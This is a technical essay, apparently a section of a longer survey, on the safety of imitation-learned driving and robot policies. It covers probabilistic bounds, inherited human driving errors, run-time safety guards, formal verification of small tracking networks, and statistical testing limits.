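The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts, and takes seriously only the models with the highest weights. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. Suppose three models remain:

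| | Brake | Hold speed |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Model 3 | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest | 60% | 10% |

The imitator has a 60 per cent chance of braking, a 10 per cent chance of holding its speed and a 30 per cent chance of querying the human. As the differences between the models shrink, it queries the human less often.

If the true model is among those the imitator treats as plausible, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the human would. Including the times it asks the human, its total probability of taking any action is at most $1 + \theta$ times the human's, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. It therefore never does anything the human would never do. But these factors multiply over time. If $\theta$ is 10 per cent at each of 100 steps, an unlikely sequence of events could become almost 14,000 times more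 likely than if the human were acting.

Cohen and colleagues prove that asking becomes rarer over time and that events which are extremely unlikely under the human stay unlikely under the imitator. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model, $A$ the number of actions and $\alpha$ a threshold that determines which models the imitator takes seriously. The true model always stays among them with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$, and the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is at most

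$$s = A\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the imitator less likely to discard the truth, but allows far more questions. In the researchers' toy example, the imitator learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. There are 531,441 equally weighted models and 17 actions, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The formula gives a limit of about $2 \times 10^{50}$ questions, which would have allowed it to ask at every step.

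The bound on unlikely events is also too loose for a safety case. Even with two models, two actions, 100 steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is below 1 only for events with a probability below about $10^{-923}$ under the human. For a run this short, multiplying the factors directly gives a tighter bound, since none exceeds 2. But $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$, so an event would still have to be rarer than one in $10^{30}$ under the human for this bound to be below 1. With these numbers, there is also up to a 10 per cent chance that the imitator discards the true model, in which case neither bound applies.

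The theorem assumes that the list includes an exact model of the human, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The engineer also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$, and the world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Finally, the human must always be available. A travel agent can take a minute to answer a question about restaurants, but a car can travel 33 metres for every second its driver takes to respond. The requests for help would also come in the situations where the imitator is most uncertain.

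### From closeness to safety

For any specification $\varphi$ that covers a drive of $T$ steps, the argument about the first mistake gives a bound of the same form as Farooq and Iqbal's for their drones:

$$P(\text{imitator breaks } \varphi) \;\leq\; P(\text{expert breaks } \varphi) + T\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the expert's own failure rate, which accurate copying can't remove. The second term is hard to make small. An hour of driving at ten decisions a second has 36,000 steps, so keeping the added risk below one in a million requires an error rate below about 3 in 100 billion per step. Confirming this from recordings alone would take roughly 340 years of driving without a single disagreement, even if every step counted as an independent test.

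A proof of stability can make much better use of a small error. Suppose the learned policy keeps the system stable, so that the effect of any disturbance after $t$ steps is at most $C\rho^t$ times its original size, with $\rho$ below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most

$$\frac{C\,(2+L)}{1-\rho}$$

times the policy's total error in its actions along the expert's drives. With $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the factor is 30 for a drive of any length. An average error of 0.0001 over 100 steps then adds at most 0.3 to the cost. The cost has to change gradually with the state and the action, so an engineer would have to penalise a shrinking gap and not just the crash itself.

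This bound depends on the stability of the imitator, not the expert, so someone has to prove stability for the learned network, as Ma, Hu and colleagues do for some systems. The proof requires equations of motion and limits on disturbances, and an engineer who has those can also try to prove the safety requirement directly. The closeness bound is more useful for qualities that nobody has written down, such as driving in a way that other road users find predictable.

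## Which human errors are inherited, and can a proof catch them?

The bound on a policy's failures includes the expert's own failures, however closely the policy follows the expert. A policy that learns from human drivers may copy bad driving in the recordings, such as tailgating. It can also fail where the drivers did nothing wrong. The recordings may lack a situation, such as a near-collision, so the policy has no example to copy, or the driver may have reacted to something the policy can't perceive, such as a horn.

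### Situations that drivers rarely record

Recordings of careful drivers contain few emergencies, which is why the cruise controller of Lin and colleagues never learned to brake hard. Cleaning the data can make the problem worse. For *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021), Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues recorded one person driving a Toyota Prius along 29 kilometres of highway. They wanted a policy for following other cars, so they removed every lane change. They also removed the moments when another car cut in, because the radar's switch to the new lead car produced impossible decelerations. The remaining training data therefore contain no cut-ins, even though a following car may need to brake suddenly when one happens.

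In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo researchers (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of rare situations using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. A classifier graded each segment by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in a simulation of that segment. The researchers compared four methods: behaviour cloning, closed-loop imitation trained in a simulator, reinforcement learning alone, and imitation combined with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward only penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The researchers counted a segment as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

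The table gives the results for policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments. Progress is the distance travelled along the route as a share of the human driver's.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
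| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. On ordinary segments it had no advantage over closed-loop imitation. It also covered less distance, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly, although adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without greatly increasing failures.

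The choice of training data mattered about as much as the reward. Closed-loop imitation trained on all the segments failed on 7.28 per cent of the hardest ones. Concentrating its training on difficult segments cut those failures by 42 per cent without any reward. The recordings evidently contained useful reactions to difficult situations, but too few to have much influence among millions of uneventful segments.

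The simulator also makes these numbers harder to interpret. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react, so a car that slowed down more than the human had could be hit from behind. In a sample of 40 failures for each method, this kind of mismatch with the recorded traffic caused 15 of the combination's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's.

Most driving systems that turn sensor data directly into a planned path still start from imitation, according to *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026), and many developers now add reinforcement learning afterwards. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a planner to correct itself early, because a correction one step before a collision is too late. Another approach is to add situations missing from the training data. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on generated near-collisions cut one planner's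 collision rate on a safety benchmark from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, but another's only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. The planner that improved most also deviated more from the recorded human paths, so it would have scored worse on a test of similarity to human drivers.

Human interventions are another source of rare data. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a planner braked at only about 2.5 m/s² when a pedestrian stepped into its path, and hit the pedestrian in a closed-loop test. Training on moments when human drivers had taken over from the system made the planner react earlier. These results are all measured failure rates, not proofs.

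### Recorded drivers who break the rules

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote German motorway rules as formulas and checked them on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds, and a vehicle that breaks a rule once fails that rule.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
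|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| No passing on the right, with exceptions | 99.2% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| All the rules checked | 36.6% |

The safe-distance rule was lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. With both vehicles at 100 km/h, it required only about 10 metres, compared with 48 metres under the formula used earlier for the following car. It required more when the follower was faster, such as 42 metres for a car doing 120 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h.

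The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3 per cent, and 63.4 per cent of vehicles broke at least one. Hardly any vehicle, then, broke two rules in the few seconds it was recorded, so the tailgaters and the speeders were mostly different drivers.

Esterle and colleagues measured violations by time rather than by vehicle. In recordings of merging traffic, drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8 per cent of the time in Germany and 4 per cent in China, assuming a reaction time of one second. In both countries, about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. These rates depend on the formula used to define a violation as well as on the drivers. Esterle and colleagues would treat a rate near 100 per cent as a probable sign of an error in the formula, which is sensible, but it means human habits influence what counts as a correct rule.

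Imitation also passes on good habits. The reward used by Lu and colleagues didn't mention traffic lights, so their combined policy had to learn to stop at red lights from the recordings. It learned this imperfectly, and one of its 40 sampled failures was a collision after running a red light.

Showing that a particular violation on the road was inherited is much harder. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving software. It covered an estimated 2.9 million vehicles and listed 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had driven through red lights or on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA said it had six reports of cars that entered a junction on red and then crashed (Carrier Management, 2025). In December 2025, it asked Tesla how the software detects and responds to signals,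 signs and lane markings. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that regulators were also examining whether the company's driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools.

NHTSA's description of the problem lists what the cars did, but not why. A car might run a red light because human drivers in its training data did, because it failed to detect the light, or because its developers left traffic lights out of the training objective. *AXE* (2026) reports the last of these problems in its own planner, which chooses among 8,192 paths derived from recorded driving. The planner's training labels omit the state of traffic lights, so it can drive through a red one. Tesla's 2022 recall of cars that rolled through stop signs didn't involve an inherited error either, because engineers had programmed that behaviour as a feature.

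### Actions based on information the policy lacks

Suppose a human driver travels at 33 m/s on a clear day. Braking at 6 m/s², the driver can stop in 91 metres, which is safe because the driver can see much further than that. If a policy copies this speed in fog and detects a stationary car only 50 metres ahead, it hits the car at 22 m/s even if it brakes just as hard. To stop in time, it would have to drive at no more than about 24 m/s. The recordings contain no example of slowing down for poor visibility, because the human never had a reason to do it.

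*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to explain the imitation gap, which arises when the expert and the imitator perceive the world differently. Imitation fails if the expert's behavior, although ideal for the expert, isn't best for someone with the imitator's information. More recordings from the same expert don't help, because the imitator needs to do something the expert never does.

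The researchers first demonstrated this in a small maze. The expert could always see the goal and went straight to it, while the imitator could see only its immediate surroundings. The best policy for the imitator was to explore until it found the goal, but none of the demonstrations included exploration, and behaviour cloning never learned it. When the expert and imitator had the same view, whether complete or limited, cloning quickly reached the best possible score.

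The driving experiment used short scenes from Waymo's public recordings of traffic. The researchers trained some policies with everything in the recordings and others with restricted information, such as nothing about objects more than four metres away. They compared behaviour cloning with a version that also used reinforcement learning to penalise collisions and leaving the road. The penalties reduced the time spent in collisions and off the road under every restriction. With the narrowest view, a cone four metres deep, the share of time in collision fell from 5.7 to 3.7 per cent. The policy trained with penalties and this view also differed more from the human drivers than the cloned one did, as the theory predicts. The researchers observed that policies trained with penalties braked hard when something came into view.

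The driving results are weaker evidence than the maze results. The penalties targeted the same events that the researchers measured, so they could have helped even without an imitation gap. And if missing information were the main cause of failure, the restrictions should have made behaviour cloning much worse. But a four-metre view, which leaves 0.4 seconds to react at 10 m/s, raised the share of scenes with a collision only from 22.2 to 24.3 per cent, so something other than missing information must have caused most of the collisions.

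Experiments with artificial experts isolate the effect better, because an engineer can change what a program perceives, whereas human drivers can't easily ignore a horn or the brake lights two cars ahead. In *RAIL* (2026), four imitation methods failed at first but matched or approached their experts' performance once expert and learner had the same information. *LEAD* (2025) reports large gains in simulated driving from reducing differences in information, such as the expert program's ability to perceive vehicles hidden from the learner's sensors.

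### When many imperfect experts make a better policy

Imitators don't always inherit their experts' errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games between players below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues' networks outscored the best players they imitated only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a network nearly always play the move it assigns the highest probability. If a network instead plays each move as often as the people in its data would, it performs like an average of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an average can't score higher than the best expert if all the experts contribute equally in every position. Choosing the most likely move amounts to a majority vote, which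 removes blunders that only a few players would make. The benefit came mainly from large improvements in a small number of positions.

A short calculation shows when voting works. Suppose each driver makes the wrong choice between two actions in 20 per cent of situations. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of $n$ drivers are wrong, with $n$ odd, is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{\,n-k}.$$

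Now suppose all the drivers share the same misconception in 15 per cent of situations, and independent errors in the remaining situations bring each driver's total error rate back to 20 per cent.

| Drivers voting | Vote wrong, independent errors | Vote wrong, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 15.0% |

Adding voters can't push the last column below 15 per cent, because in those situations nobody votes for the right action. Voting also amplifies errors that most people make. If 60 per cent of drivers would tailgate in some situation, a majority vote of 25 drivers favours tailgating 85 per cent of the time.

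The chess results show a similar limit. A network trained on the games of players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues found that those players' moves varied less, and suggest this is why. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20 per cent of a set of facts. The model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly, but the experts' errors were random and independent, whereas Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions.

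They also show that a model can outperform its sources without cancelling out their errors if people contribute more data on the subjects they know best. With following distance, the drivers who tailgate contribute more of the data on driving close to another car. Most motorway vehicles kept each rule that Maierhofer and colleagues checked, so a single vote among all the drivers would favour keeping every rule. But a policy learns what to do in each situation, and careful drivers are rarely eight metres behind another car at 100 km/h. If careful drivers spend 1 per cent of their time that close and an equal number of tailgaters spend 50 per cent, the tailgaters provide 98 per cent of the data on what to do at that distance.

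A network trained on squared error averages the drivers' actions, which smooths out individual lapses but keeps any error that most drivers make in the same direction. Acerbo and colleagues saw this smoothing even with one driver, whose quick corrections disappeared from the learned policy.

### What a proof can catch

A requirement that doesn't come from the recordings can expose all of these failures, but whether it catches a given one depends on what the engineer puts into the proof.

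A proof that covers only familiar states misses failures in situations that the recordings lack. For example, the data of Acerbo and colleagues include no cars cutting in. If an engineer bases the range of traffic situations on those data, the verifier might correctly certify a policy that would hit a car that cuts in.

A proof can catch bad driving inherited from the data only if the requirement forbids it. By the circularity argument, a requirement inferred from the same drivers may permit the bad habit, but an independent requirement can also be too lenient. A policy that keeps a 25-metre gap at 100 km/h breaks the 48-metre rule but satisfies the 10-metre rule that Maierhofer and colleagues used.

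To catch failures due to missing information, the proof must model what the policy perceives. Let $O(s)$ be the set of all observations that the sensors might produce in state $s$. The check on the next action then has to be

$$\forall s\;\; \forall z \in O(s):\; \text{action } \pi(z) \text{ is safe in state } s.$$

If the model assumes perfect information, the proof checks only the action $\pi(s)$. In the fog example, the policy would then receive information about the stationary car long before its sensors could detect it, so it might pass. If the model limited detection to 50 metres, the proof would correctly fail. The speed rule of Maierhofer and colleagues requires a vehicle to be able to stop within its field of view, which they set at 200 metres. For a policy in fog, the engineer has to use the range of the car's sensors in fog instead.

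A counterexample shows that the policy fails but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. More recordings may help if the situation was missing from the training data, but they won't help if most drivers share the fault or if the policy can't perceive what the drivers reacted to.

### When a good driver breaks the rule

Some violations in human recordings are good driving. If a lorry has broken down in a lane next to a solid line, a careful driver waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic, crosses the line and passes. A specification that forbids crossing solid lines classifies this as an error. If it also requires the car to reach its destination eventually, and there is no other way past the lorry, every policy will fail the check, however well it drives.

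Written rules can also conflict with each other. Esterle and colleagues point out that German law gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, but also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends, without making either rule an exception to the other. They also show that a formula can create a conflict, using an earlier definition of impeding traffic that compares a car's speed with the average around it. If the definition allows a car to drive 20 km/h below that average, and the surrounding traffic averages 130 km/h where the limit is 100, the car must drive at 110 or more to avoid impeding traffic and at 100 or less to obey the speed limit.

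One solution is to write the exceptions into the rule, as Esterle and colleagues do for several German rules. For the solid line, this gives

$$\Box\,\big(\text{solid line} \wedge \neg\,\text{lane blocked} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{cross}\big).$$

A verifier can check this like any other formula, but somebody has to define "blocked". If it means the vehicle ahead is stationary, the policy may cross the line to overtake a queue at a red light.

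Another solution is to rank the rules. Maierhofer and colleagues mention "rulebooks", which order rules by importance for cases where a vehicle can't or needn't obey all of them. In a simple version, the choice between two plans depends on the most important rule on which they differ. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and obeying solid lines third. The vehicle would then cross a solid line to pass the lorry if the oncoming lane were clear, but wait behind it if a car were coming.

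Ranking the rules makes the proof harder. To show that a policy never crosses the line without good reason, the verifier has to check the policy's plan and also show that every alternative would break a more important rule. People also have to choose the ranking as part of the specification. If they rank keeping up with traffic above keeping a safe distance, tailgating counts as correct behaviour, and a policy that learned it from human drivers will pass verification.

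## What can be guaranteed when the policy is too large to verify?

No current tool can prove even a simple collision rule in closed loop for a policy with millions of parameters. An engineer can instead prove something about a smaller component that has final control of the car, or run the whole system many times and calculate how often it might fail.

### Checking every action

A run-time guard checks each action the policy sends to the car's controls. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, as the braking rule did in the cruise controller learned from human drivers.

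A guard has to act while a collision is still avoidable. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, therefore define the safe actions in a state $s$ as

$$A(s) = \{\,a : \exists\,\pi\;\,\forall\,\sigma,\ \text{no collision follows}\,\},$$

where $\pi$ is some way for the car to continue after $a$, and $\sigma$ is anything the other drivers might do within their physical limits. The guard stores one such continuation, for example braking to a stop, as a fallback. It accepts a new action only if it can find a new fallback to go with it, and otherwise carries out the stored one. A car that starts with a fallback therefore always has one, whatever the policy proposes.

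Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which gave the 48-metre gap for the following car, uses braking as the fallback. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed these rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car that obeys them should never cause an accident, but another car can still hit it if traffic has boxed it in.

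*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the full formula for the minimum gap. With a reaction time of $\rho$ and the notation used so far, it is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2c},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $a$ is the follower's maximum acceleration during the reaction time, and $b$ and $c$ are again the follower's reliable braking and the leader's hardest braking. Multiplying out the square gives the same condition that Prebet and colleagues used for their highway controller, with the follower accelerating at its limit.

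Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, the reaction time is 1 second, $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $c = 8$ m/s². The follower covers 31 metres before it brakes. By then it is doing 32 m/s and needs another 102 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 56. The gap must therefore be at least 77 metres. With a reaction time of half a second, 55 metres would be enough.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that two cars in one lane never collide under this rule. As with the highway controller, the proof covers every acceleration the rule allows, so a network of any size can choose among them.

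Strauss and Mitsch also generated monitors that check whether the proof still applies on the road. Each monitor is a formula that tests whether the change between two successive measurements is possible under the mathematical model. For example, if the leader loses 0.9 m/s in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 9 m/s², and a proof that assumes at most 8 m/s² no longer applies. Such a monitor detects a violated assumption only after the violation has occurred, which may be too late to avoid a crash.

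### Guarding an imitator of human drivers

Geiger and Straehle added a safeguard to a policy that imitates drivers recorded on a German motorway. The policy chooses a forward and a sideways acceleration, and the safeguard divides the possible combinations into boxes. For the middle of each box, it calculates how much distance would remain if the car then braked or swerved and the other drivers acted in the worst possible way.

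A limit on how fast this margin can change extends the result to the rest of the box. Suppose a certain acceleration leaves at least 2 metres to spare, and each change of 1 m/s² can reduce the margin by at most 4 metres. Then every acceleration within 0.5 m/s² of it is also safe. The guard leaves actions in safe boxes unchanged and moves any other action into the nearest safe box.

The imitator learns by adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the imitator's driving from the human recordings, and the imitator is rewarded for making the two hard to tell apart. The table shows the results for the more flexible of the experiment's two kinds of policy. The distances, presumably in metres, are between the imitator's path and the human driver's over four seconds.

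| Training method | Average distance | Final distance | Runs with a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no guard | 0.44 | 1.22 | 11% |
| Imitation with a penalty for collisions | 0.53 | 1.50 | 11% |
| Guard added after training | 0.59 | 1.72 | 0% |
| Guard present during training | 0.57 | 1.68 | 0% |

The guard eliminated the crashes but moved the imitator's path about 30 per cent further from the human's. The collision penalty didn't reduce crashes, although Geiger and Straehle suspect that this was partly because their data set was small, with about 1,500 recordings.

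The zero crash rate relies on some simplifications. The other cars repeated their recorded movements, and the researchers removed them from the simulation once they were behind the guarded car. They also excluded starting situations that were already unsafe. These choices are reasonable, since no guard can prevent a crash in every situation, but they mean the experiment tests the guard largely under the guard's own assumptions.

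Adding a guard only after training can in theory make imitation much worse. Geiger and Straehle describe a driver who always keeps a steady distance from the car ahead. An imitator without a guard occasionally gets too close, but it has learned to recover. A guard added later blocks the unsafe step and sends the car onto a side strip. The policy never visited that strip in training, so it stays there. In the worst case, the extra imitation error grows with the square of the drive's length, but only linearly if the guard is present during training. In their experiment, the difference between adding the guard during training and adding it afterward was tiny.

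The method also becomes impractical when the policy must choose many actions at once. Dividing each action's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two accelerations, but 100 trillion for a robot with 14 joints. A guard that prepares for the worst every other driver might do can also be overcautious, whereas people often balance safety and progress well.

A guard also needs the positions of other road users. *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022) describes InterFuser, a research system in which a safety controller restricts the car's actions to a safe set. The controller relies on the outputs of a large network that interprets the sensor data. If the network misses a pedestrian, the controller may allow an action that would be safe only if the pedestrian weren't there.

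### Verifying the network that follows the plan

Some large networks output a path instead of a single action. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, present SaGe-MP, which leaves such a planner unverified and adds a tracking network of at most 100 neurons to steer the robot along the path. If $x_k$ is the robot's state at step $k$, $p_k$ a point on the path and $w_k$ a disturbance, the closed loop is

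$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\ \pi(p_{k+1} - x_k, \dots, p_{k+N} - x_k),\ w_k\big).$$

The planner doesn't appear in this equation. Its path is a fixed list of numbers, so the verifier only has to analyze the small tracking network $\pi$ and the equations of motion $f$. It uses bound propagation to compute the reachable set for each of 100 steps, covering every starting state in a region and every disturbance up to a stated size. If all the sets avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the program adds the path to a library. Otherwise it discards the path and samples another from the planner.

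The tracking network has to be small. When Nath and colleagues computed reachable sets for a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the sets grew without limit, even though the simulated paths stayed close together. Most of their tracking networks have two layers of 8 neurons. Verifying one path took about two minutes for a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane and 36 minutes for one that moves in three dimensions and has 12 state variables. The second proof covers five seconds of flight past a single spherical obstacle, from starting positions within 10 centimetres of a chosen point along each axis.

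Without certification, the planar quadcopter was safe in 78.5 per cent of cases when it carried out 126 plans from a diffusion planner directly, and in 94.4 per cent when it used the tracking network. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, as the planner for a simulated wheeled robot, only 16 per cent of 50 tracked runs were safe. Restricting the robots to certified paths made every run provably safe from the chosen starting region. The program achieved this by rejecting the planners' bad paths, without improving the planners themselves. The researchers also ran a physical wheeled robot on paths that Gemini had drawn from photographs, including one that deliberately crossed a burger while avoiding other food. The robot stayed inside the computed sets.

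These proofs don't limit what the planner can propose. During operation, the planner proposes a path and the robot follows the most similar one in the library, so the planner only influences which certified path the robot takes. If no stored path is similar, the robot may do something quite different from what the planner proposed.

Nath and colleagues give a formula for how large the library has to be. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the planner's proposals resemble a certain path, and that all of these would pass verification. To store at least one of them with 95 per cent probability, the program needs about

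$$\frac{\ln 20}{q} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

samples. A common manoeuvre with $q = 0.02$ takes 150. An emergency manoeuvre that the planner proposes once in 10,000 times takes 30,000, and at two minutes each, verifying them one after another would take about six weeks. The formula assumes no disturbances, and a graphics processor can verify several paths at once, but rare manoeuvres are still the ones most likely to be missing.

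The proof also requires known obstacle positions and accurate equations of motion. In some experiments, a second network replaced those equations, so the proof applied to the motion that network predicted. None of the planners in these experiments learned from human demonstrations, and all except Gemini learned from paths computed by an optimisation program. The method would work equally well with a planner that imitates people, because it does not depend on how the planner produces its paths.

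### What a clean test record establishes

Testing requires no access to the policy's weights and no equations of motion. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is so high that this falls below 5 per cent, a clean record would be a surprising stroke of luck. The upper limit on $p$ at 95 per cent confidence is therefore the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

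$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred clean trials show that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one of those three million trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in a million.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to road deaths. They put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. They estimated that showing this would take 30 billion miles of driving. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula above gives 90 billion. They add that changing a single line of the planning software means starting again, since nobody can know whether it has introduced a new failure.

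Simulation makes it practical to run more trials, but it can still miss rare failures. For one quadcopter path, Nath and colleagues ran a million simulations and found seven collisions. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have a 93 per cent chance of finding no collisions. The reachable set for this path overlapped the obstacle, so the verifier correctly did not certify it.

Even 100 trials can be a lot for a physical robot. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) note in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that researchers often evaluate behaviour-cloned robots with fewer than 50. The paper's statistical method gives the tightest possible lower limit on the success rate for a given number of trials, and it needs no information about the policy, the robot or the physics.

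One robot learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. When other objects were on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, so its true success rate was at least 64.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, which gives a lower limit of 3.5 per cent. Even if all 50 trials had succeeded, the robot could still fail up to 5.8 per cent of the time.

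The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and run under the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues recommend deciding on the number of trials and the choice of starting positions before the test. Continuing until the results look good invalidates the calculation, and so does testing while the sunset changes the light in the room.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) compares the regions that trials and proofs can cover. Their program trains a controller on a small region, tests it there with random simulations, and enlarges the region if there are no failures. The final region was 6 times as large as the mathematically certified one for balancing a pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadcopter. These ratios compare volumes in many dimensions, which makes the quadcopter's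 gain look bigger than it is. If the quadcopter has the usual 12 state variables and the cart 4, both regions are about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. The certified regions also belonged to conventional controllers, so the difference in size comes partly from the change of controller and partly from the weaker guarantee.

### A small model of where the car crashes

A clean record gives one number for all the conditions in the test. In *QuantiVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2024) also wanted to know which conditions are dangerous. They described each simulated traffic scenario with 12 parameters, such as another car's speed, fog density and the height of the sun. A simulation with parameters $\theta$ gives $m(\theta)$, the smallest distance between the automated car and another road user. This distance must be at least 0.2 metres.

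A small network $f$ then learns to predict $m(\theta)$. This surrogate has two layers of 50 neurons, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. The program measures the surrogate's largest error $\lambda$ over $K$ random simulations. If

$$K \geq \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 1\right),$$

then with confidence $1 - \eta$ the error exceeds $\lambda$ in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. The last step is to prove that $f(\theta) - \lambda \geq 0.2$ for every $\theta$. In any case where the surrogate's error is at most $\lambda$, the car then keeps its distance, so

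$$P\big(m(\theta) \geq 0.2\big) \;\geq\; P\big(|f(\theta) - m(\theta)| \leq \lambda\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \epsilon.$$

Li and colleagues chose an error rate of 1 per cent and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, for which the formula requires 1,582 simulations. Counting failures directly would support the same statement about the driving system after only 688 runs without a failure. The proof about the surrogate doesn't strengthen that statement, but the surrogate also shows how the risk varies with speed, weather and light.

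The group tested InterFuser in nine cases, covering five kinds of traffic scenario, four of them at two locations each. They reported five cases as safe, though only two met the stricter surrogate-based standard for all parameter values. In others, the surrogate was too inaccurate for a proof. Its error in one emergency-braking case was 8.2 metres, but fell to 1.3 metres when the program considered only the half of the range with a higher sun. In the remaining cases, the car hit or came too close to other road users despite InterFuser's safety controller. One pedestrian-crossing scenario had 591 such failures in one half of the parameter range and 144 in the other. These failures could come from errors in perception or from a safe set that is too permissive.

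Unusually large surrogate errors also revealed behaviour that a collision test would miss. InterFuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no apparent reason. The requirement permits this, since a stationary car keeps its distance from everything ahead. The group's earlier paper, *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022), found the same fault in another driving system in 26 of 3,000 runs of a junction scenario. The researchers discarded those runs and retrained the surrogate, which cut its error from 12.0 to 2.7 metres. A guarantee calculated this way doesn't cover runs in which the car stops unexpectedly.

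*GAS* (2022) uses polynomials instead of networks as surrogates for complete vehicle systems, including perception. It argues that uncertainty in perception and control makes it impossible or impractical to prove that a vehicle will never break a safety rule, so developers aim for a high probability that it won't.

### When conditions change

All these bounds are averages over the conditions in the test. Suppose a car completes 3,000 trips, 30 of them in fog, without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate. If the car fails on 5 per cent of foggy trips and never otherwise, its overall failure rate is 0.05 per cent, so the bound is correct, and the chance of seeing no failures in such a test is 22 per cent. If the car then moves to a region where half of all trips are foggy, its failure rate rises to 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times the bound.

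Changes that look trivial to a person may impair a network's performance. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues changed the colours of objects that robots had learned to handle. A lime-green can on a beige floor greatly reduced one robot's performance, while another robot still performed well with a blue cube. They conclude that intuition is a poor guide to which changes are harmful and that robots need testing under the new conditions. The 64.1 per cent limit for the ice-pouring robot would have been badly wrong with a red object on the table.

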